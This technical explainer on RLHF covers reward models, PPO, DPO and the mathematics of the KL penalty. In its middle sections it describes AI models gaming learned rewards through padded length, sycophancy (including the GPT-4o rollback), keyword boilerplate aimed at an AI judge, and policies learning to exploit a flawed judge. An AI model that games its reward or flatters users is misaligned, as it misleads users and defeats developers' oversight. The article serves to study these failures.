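# PPO, DPO and the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback

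## How a language model is trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which responses are better. Developers apply it to a model that can already write fluent text, to make its answers more useful and less harmful. In the classic form, people compare responses, and a second network learns to predict their choices and gives each response a numerical score, called the reward. Further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original version. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that most of the early large systems used for this further training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which came later, fits the model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward network or reinforcement learning.

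A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This makes the model a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a *policy* and written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Training on preferences shifts probability from some responses to others.

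In pretraining, developers fit a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) points out that predicting a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. Training on human preferences is meant to address this difference. The paper describes InstructGPT, the version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that preceded ChatGPT, and the three steps used to train it became the standard pipeline.

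### Demonstrations and comparisons

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to predict those answers token by token. The later steps start from the resulting model. Developers also keep a copy of it, usually frozen, as the *reference model*, and measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

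Good demonstrations are expensive to write, and people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) also points out that training a model to imitate demonstrations treats all departures from the example alike, whether the model invents a fact or chooses a different synonym.

The second step therefore collects comparisons. A *preference pair* consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments people had trouble giving consistent absolute scores, such as marks out of ten, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four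 responses yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so about 33,000 prompts produced many more pairs.

These judgements are noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a single comparison is weak evidence about quality. The next step therefore needs a statistical model that accounts for the noise.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a score $r$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

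$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one will defeat the other.

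The predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The derivation of DPO also relies on predictions being unaffected by such shifts.

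A *reward model* is a network that learns such scores from preference pairs. Developers typically take the supervised model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They then train it to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the preference pairs. For each pair, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the human actually made. If the chosen response already scores 1 higher, the loss is about 0.31. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction in training is correspondingly larger. The whole procedure amounts to logistic regression with a very large network supplying the features.

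Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predict a labeller's choices roughly as well as another labeller's choices do. They split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%.

The Bradley-Terry model simplifies how people choose. Its formula makes a mistaken choice almost impossible when the gap between two scores is large enough, but people make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that the human answers at random 10% of the time. Using a single score is a more serious simplification because it assumes that all labellers share one standard, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their survey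 of the statistics of RLHF. Suppose 73% of labellers firmly prefer one answer and 27% firmly prefer the other. The fitted gap will be about 1, the same as if every labeller leaned slightly towards the first. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

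### KL divergence and the shared objective

In the third step, the policy generates responses to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts without human labels for this stage of InstructGPT. This approach is useful because the reward model can score as many responses as the developers can generate.

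But the score is only an estimate of what people want, and a policy that maximises it freely may end up with responses that exploit the reward model's errors (*reward hacking*). Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and they measure the movement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

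The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over responses drawn from the policy. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert relies on the fact that this divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical.

For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, A and B. If the reference model gives each a probability of 50% and the policy gives A 90% and B 10%, the KL divergence is $0.9 \log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions would give about 0.51, so the order matters. RLHF uses the first order, which averages over the policy's own responses. For real text, the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so InstructGPT's training applied the penalty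 token by token.

With this in hand, the objective of the third step is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

with the KL divergence averaged over prompts as well. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drift, and a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference model. In the toy case, let A have a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. Moving from 50% to 90% on A raises the expected reward by 0.4. At $\beta = 0.5$ the penalty is about 0.18 and the move pays. At $\beta = 2$ the penalty is about 0.74, and the policy would have done better to stay where it was.

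Some systems add to this formula. For example, OpenAI also trained the final InstructGPT models on some of the original pretraining text during the third step, because RLHF alone had lowered their results on several standard language benchmarks. Nearly all of the work on PPO and DPO still involves the trade-off between reward and drift.

### On-policy and offline training

PPO and DPO start from the same objective but optimize it differently. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods. PPO is *on-policy*, meaning that at each stage of training the current policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the update uses those scores. DPO in its original form is *offline*. It trains on a fixed dataset of preference pairs collected beforehand, and the policy generates no responses during training.

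In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) start from the objective used in earlier RLHF work. They rearrange it so that the policy's probabilities, compared with those of the reference model, replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. This combines fitting a reward model and optimising a policy into one stage, with a loss of the same form as the reward-model loss above.

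PPO has to generate a great deal of text during training, which is slow. DPO avoids this by training on a fixed dataset of response pairs, but those pairs may come from an older model or a different one, and may contain few responses like those the policy now tends to produce. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this could limit exploration and so the quality of the result, though whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

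"On-policy" describes the responses that the policy trains on, regardless of when people supply their labels. A developer can collect every human comparison in advance, fit one reward model, and still run PPO on-policy against it. Ziegler and colleagues use "online" and "offline" to describe whether labelling continues while the policy trains. For summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy trained with continuing labels 71% of the time, but continuing to label made little difference on simpler tasks of writing in a given style. DPO can also run for more than one round. Lambert describes current practice as many rounds of feedback and optimisation, in which DPO is one of several interchangeable methods.

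### From simulated robots to language models

The method was developed for other tasks before it was applied to language models. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by showing people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asking which was better. One simulated robot learnt to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, in under an hour, though a reward function for a backflip would have been hard to write by hand. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-2, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and added a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. When the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons to write in a given style, people preferred its output to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising worked less well,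 and after 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick check on accuracy.

Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries in 2020 with larger models, closer supervision of the labellers and a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had learnt only from examples. Some of this advantage came from the models trained on preferences writing longer summaries. In 2022, InstructGPT extended the method from one task to many kinds of instructions, and labellers preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. DPO followed in May 2023, tested on models of up to 6 billion parameters. According to Lambert, many groups were then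 struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and they did not find data and settings that made DPO work until about the autumn. DPO then spread through openly released models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2.

By 2025 and 2026, human comparisons were no longer the only source of reward. Liu and colleagues describe two others. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a capable language model replaces the human labeller and picks the better of two responses, sometimes by following a written list of principles. The mathematics is unchanged, but the result depends on how closely the model's judgements match people's. The second source is the *verifiable reward*, which a program computes with a check such as a unit test for code or a known answer to a mathematical problem. Where such a check exists, no learned reward model is needed. These checks cover correctness far better than helpfulness or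 tone, so Liu and colleagues regard verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback.

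## How a model exploits a learned reward

A reward model learns from a limited set of responses and predicts people's preferences best for similar text. Reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes, so the reward model has to score responses that look less and less like its training data. When it scores a response too highly, training makes similar responses more common. Researchers call the score that training maximises the *proxy reward* and the quality that developers want the *true reward*. *Over-optimisation* is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but the true reward falls.

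### How selection picks out errors

Some of the problem arises even without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. If every score is the true reward plus a random error, the winner is probably a good response, but its error is also probably positive. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically overestimates the item's value.

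Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the effect for a simple case. Suppose that true rewards and errors are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero. Then among responses with a proxy score of $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true reward} \mid \text{proxy} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

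When the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 has an expected true reward of 1, and a response that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2. The proxy overestimates both, but a higher score still predicts a higher true reward. Random error of this sort can't make the expected true reward fall as the score rises. For that to happen, the errors have to get worse among the highest-scoring responses.

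Unfamiliar text can cause such errors. For example, a reward model trained only on cases where the longer answer is better may learn that longer is always better, and keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length adds nothing. Gao and colleagues, who give this example, treat both effects as forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They expect the failure on unfamiliar text to account for most of the decline in their experiments.

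A flaw that affects few responses can still do a lot of damage. Khalaf and colleagues built a proxy that matched the true reward except among the top-scoring 5% of responses to one prompt, where a higher score meant a worse response. A single random response has a 5% chance of landing in that region, the best of 10 has a 40% chance, and the best of 50 has a 92% chance. With about 50 or more samples, a tuned method that selected less aggressively earned about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n.

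Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger in best-of-n and similar methods. It may rise and then fall, improve throughout, or decline from the start, so the theorem doesn't support their description of the rise and fall as inevitable. Which outcome occurs depends on the reward model, so it has to be measured.

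### Measuring over-optimisation

Measuring the true reward with human judges would have taken a great many labels, so Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model. They used both best-of-n and PPO, and added a KL penalty to PPO only in a separate test of its effect.

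Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues describe its path in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The fitted curves for the gold score are

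$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the gain from optimisation and $\beta$ describes how quickly over-optimisation erodes it. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The scores are scaled so that the initial policy averages 0 and the gold scores have a variance of 1.

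The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, which are illustrative values rather than fitted ones, the peak is at $d = 2$, where the gold score is $2 \times (0.8 - 0.4) = 0.8$. The KL divergence there is 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. At $d = 3$, which corresponds to the best of about 22,000, the gold score falls to 0.6, so the extra sampling has made the answers worse.

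Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes on the data, and no theory predicts them. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using results for up to 1,000 samples, did then predict the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Its shape does seem to extend beyond PPO, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also fits DPO and related methods.

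Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and were more robust to optimisation. For PPO, $\alpha$ was nearly the same at every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A small change in $\beta$ has a large effect because the PPO curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha$ again at an illustrative 0.8, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 to about 28 and raises the gold score there from 1.1 to 1.6.

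More preference data also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score over one pass, but one pass over four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is only weak evidence that larger policies don't over-optimise more, because the experiment covered only two sizes.

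PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or deterioration. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In PPO, each update starts from the result of the last one, and without a penalty the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal and add little KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

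### What a KL penalty did to the gold score

Gao and colleagues then added KL penalties of various strengths to PPO, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, so it affected the gold score much as stopping the run early would.

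This result makes the KL penalty look less useful than its standard place in RLHF would suggest. Stopping early still helps if training would otherwise run past the peak, but a developer could get the same benefit by saving copies of the policy during training and choosing the best. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding may be particularly sensitive to their training settings, most of which were defaults. PPO also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent versions, which slows its drift from the initial policy even when the KL penalty is set to zero. Gao and colleagues could not explain why this limit seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than the penalty did.

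### What exploitation looks like in text

The averages hide some odd individual cases. Gao and colleagues show what best-of-n returned for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" with a small proxy reward model of 12 million parameters:

| Responses sampled | Answer returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
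| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored the tornado far above the correct answer. The gold model ranked those two correctly but, like the proxy, scored the pothole above the sponge. The gold model is also a reward model, and the experiments measure only how far the proxy departs from it. They don't measure any gap between the gold model's scores and people's choices, or between those choices and what is good for people.

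Human ratings show the same rise and fall. Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries of Reddit posts against a reward model to different degrees and asked people to rate the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people liked them less and less while the predicted preference kept rising, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to people's choices. The most heavily optimised summaries were garbled and used the same stock phrases for unrelated posts.

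Most exploitation is harder to spot because the text still reads well. Length is the best-documented case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal et al. (2023) studied RLHF in three settings and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer responses. Training policies with a reward based only on length reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised models. After trying a range of ways to counter the effect, they traced it mainly to the reward models, which had learned biases towards length from the preference data. Either longer answers really were better in these settings, or the evaluations that showed the improvement were also biased towards length.

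The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups length with excessive politeness, formatting and *sycophancy* (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts). All of these correlate with approval in the comparisons, and a policy can produce more of them without getting better at the task.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Sycophancy caused the best-known failure of this kind in a commercial product. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the process took about 24 hours.

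OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses to too much attention to short-term feedback. It lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the signals OpenAI uses to shape its models. The second, fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), states that the update added a reward signal based on those ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company said the model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

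OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. None of the evaluations used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users in the trial seemed to like it.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no reward curves or measurements of drift, so outsiders can't tell how much the new signal contributed. If the explanation is right, this case differs from the riddle about the sponge, where the reward model misjudged an unfamiliar response. Users may well have meant their thumbs-up, and the mistake was to treat approval in the moment as the goal. A more accurate model of the ratings would not have fixed that. The trial offered little protection either, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings.

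### Newer reward models and language models as judges

Reward models have become much larger since 2022, and over-optimisation has persisted. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons $M$, a relationship Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe neatly. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found each proxy's peak gold score under best-of-$n$ selection, with $n$ up to 8,192.

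The peak grew very slowly, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. Raising $M$ from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to $M$. Growth with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the square root. The trend persisted when the experimenters added noise that reversed about a third of the labels.

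Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on the gain from a simplified model, in which a policy chooses among responses with independent, normally distributed rewards. Up to constants, the limit is $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Moving further from the reference model helps only while $K$ is below about $\log M$. Beyond that, the comparisons contain too little information to guide the policy, and it risks over-optimisation. Ten times as much data would therefore justify raising the KL divergence by only about 2.3. But the experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and they used no human judgements. The rule is therefore a guide to how the allowed KL divergence should grow with the amount of data, but it can't supply a setting for a PPO run.

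Some recent runs never reach the decline. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that are language models and generate text. One experiment used such a model to train policies with online DPO, which collects new responses during training, and varied the KL coefficient from 0.1 down to 0.002. Lowering the coefficient improved both the proxy and gold scores, and the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on an Elo scale. The KL divergence at those peaks was only 0.06 and 0.89, by a smoothed measure that the paper treats with caution, so these policies may have stopped while the gold score was still rising. Even so, keeping a policy too close to its reference model can prevent much of the improvement that a reward model could provide.

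When a language model replaces people as the judge, the policy can exploit that model's errors. Wang and colleagues point out that the reward then reflects the judge's own blind spots and preferences about wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote an AI agent's instructions to improve its scores. One judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser made the agent wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of them. The scores went up, but the explanations were no better. The paper also reports that the checks developers run on a judge beforehand can overstate its accuracy. After tuning on a subset of 15 directories, a judge matched human labels 80% of the time, but only 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 code repositories.

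A judge's flaw affects training only if the policy writes responses that benefit from it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes policies trained with a language-model judge as their only reward and no KL penalty. To check the method, the experimenters deliberately built a flawed judge that accepted any answer without the usual box around the final result. One policy began exploiting the flaw at step 150 of 300, after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers. Another policy trained with the same judge wrote only 5 unboxed answers in 76,800 samples and never learnt to exploit the flaw.

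## What the KL penalty does

Without the KL penalty, training would aim for a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response to a prompt. The penalty changes that target to a reweighted version of the reference model, which keeps some probability on every response the reference model could give. An exact formula for this policy shows how the penalty discourages exploits and why it can't identify them. DPO relies on the same formula.

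### The best policy under the penalty

The derivation takes a few lines of algebra, which Lambert sets out in full. For a single prompt, the reward and the KL divergence are both averages over the policy's responses, so they fit into one average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $\beta$ and reversing the sign turns this into a minimisation with the same solution:

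$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

The term $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, and subtracting a logarithm is the same as dividing inside one. The two terms therefore merge:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

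This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The difficulty is that the denominators for all possible responses don't add up to 1, so they don't form a probability distribution. Dividing each of them by their total fixes this:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp(r(x,y')/\beta)\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

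The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy doesn't affect $Z(x)$, which depends only on the reference model, the reward and $\beta$. The KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. At $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by about 2.7. At $\beta = 2$ the factor is about 1.6, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it is about 7.4.

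Training is still necessary even though we know the formula for $\pi^*$, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write, which is far too many to compute, and a neural network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly. PPO moves the policy towards $\pi^*$ step by step, while DPO uses comparisons in which $Z(x)$ cancels.

### An example with one exploit

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a dull answer, a good answer and an exploit. The reference model almost never produces the exploit, but the reward model scores it far too highly.

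| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull answer | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| Good answer | 0.299 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 6 | −2 |

At $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^6 \approx 403$. The products are 0.700, 0.813 and 0.403, with a total of 1.916. Dividing by that total gives the dull answer 36.5%, the good answer 42.4% and the exploit 21.1%. The expected true reward is then about $0.424 - 2 \times 0.211$, or almost exactly zero. The same calculation for other values of $\beta$ gives:

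| Policy | Dull | Good | Exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.305 | 0.297 | 0 |
| $\beta = 2$ | 57.7% | 40.6% | 1.7% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 36.5% | 42.4% | 21.1% | 1.69 | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.4% | 1.3% | 98.2% | 5.91 | −1.95 | 6.71 |

As $\beta$ decreases, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward improves slightly and then drops sharply. This is over-optimisation. Each row shows the exact optimum for its $\beta$, so the drop is not due to sampling noise or a failure of the training algorithm, and a better optimiser would only reach the bad policy at $\beta = 0.5$ more reliably.

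The KL penalty subtracts more reward from a policy that favors responses the reference model rarely gives. A policy that always gave the exploit would have a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.001)$, or about 6.9, compared with about 1.2 for one that always gave the good answer. At $\beta = 1$, the exploit's penalty is larger than its proxy reward of 6. At $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty is about 3.5, so the exploit still has a positive net reward.

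But the penalty depends only on how rare a response is under the reference model. If the 0.001 response had been an excellent answer with a true reward of 6, the penalty would have suppressed it just as much. The penalty is small for an exploit that the reference model already uses often, such as padding an answer. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning for image generators, where the penalty applies to samples whose high reward is deserved as well as to those whose reward is spurious.

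Tuning $\beta$ can't fix this. In the example, the highest expected true reward at any $\beta$ is about 0.37, although always giving the good answer would earn 1. Correcting the reward model has a much larger effect. If it scored the exploit at −2, the policy at $\beta = 0.5$ would have an expected true reward of 0.76 instead of −1.95. A developer who trusts the reward model can use a smaller $\beta$, but this is dangerous if the reward model is wrong.

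### The objective as Bayesian inference

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief using evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. The best policy is then the posterior, which is the reference model updated to account for the reward. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of this equivalence and connects it to older work that treats control as an inference problem.

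The comparison is most literal when the reward $r$ is the logarithm of a probability, such as the probability that a text is inoffensive. Then $\exp(r)$ is that probability, and at $\beta = 1$, $\pi^*$ is the distribution of texts the reference model would write, given that they are inoffensive. Suppose the reference model writes only two texts, A and B, with equal probability, and A has a 90% chance of being inoffensive while B has a 30% chance. At $\beta = 1$, the updated probabilities are 75% for A and 25% for B. At $\beta = 0.5$, the evidence counts twice, and A rises to 90%. At $\beta = 2$, it counts half as much, and A falls to about 63%.

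A learned reward usually isn't the log-probability of a well-defined event, but reading it as one still shows how much confidence in the reward a given $\beta$ implies. In the exploit example, setting $\beta = 1$ means treating the exploit's 5-point lead over the good answer as evidence of about 148 to 1 in its favour. Few reward models are reliable enough on text unlike their training data to justify that much confidence.

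Korbak and colleagues see the main benefit as separating two problems that reinforcement learning tends to combine. A developer first chooses a target distribution, then approximates it. A poor result may come from a bad target or a bad approximation. The approximation need not involve training, since a system can draw several responses from the original model and discard the unacceptable ones.

Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory gives little help with choosing $\beta$ or other training settings, and that it does not explain why expected reward in earlier RLHF experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

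### What happens when β is zero

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the reward outweighs the reference probabilities. If one response has the highest reward, the best policy gives only that response, however unlikely it was under the reference policy. In the example, that response is the exploit, so the policy's true reward is −2.

Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and distinguish it from reward hacking. It would happen even with a perfect reward model. If one poem scored slightly higher than every other, the policy that maximises reward would answer every request for a poem with that one. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made text less fluent and less varied.

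Variety has some value even when a question has a single right answer. If a model always writes the same thing, developers can't use the spread of its probability over different answers as a rough sign of its uncertainty, or improve accuracy by sampling several solutions and taking the most common result.

Without a penalty, the objective leads to this collapse, but actual training may stop long before reaching it. The policy takes a limited number of steps from its starting point and can learn only from responses it happens to sample.

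### Four purposes

Developers use the penalty for several reasons, and a better reward model would remove only some of them.

Reward accuracy is the reason for the penalty most directly related to over-optimisation. The penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, where the reward model is assumed to work well. But the reward model may be inaccurate even on the reference model's typical outputs if the preference pairs came from a different model. It may also be reliable on some responses that the reference model rarely writes.

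The KL penalty also helps keep the policy's text fluent. Preference pairs may contain little broken or repetitive text, so the reward model's scores for such text are hard to predict. The reference model gives it very low probability, so the penalty strongly discourages the policy from producing it. This protection would be unnecessary if the reward model reliably gave such text low scores.

Diversity is a separate matter because an accurate reward doesn't guarantee it. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows what the penalty preserves. For two responses to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

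$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Under the KL penalty, responses with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. Korbak et al. regard this as a strength because it preserves the reference model's variety. The disadvantage, as He et al. point out, is that a rare response stays rare even when it is as good as a common one.

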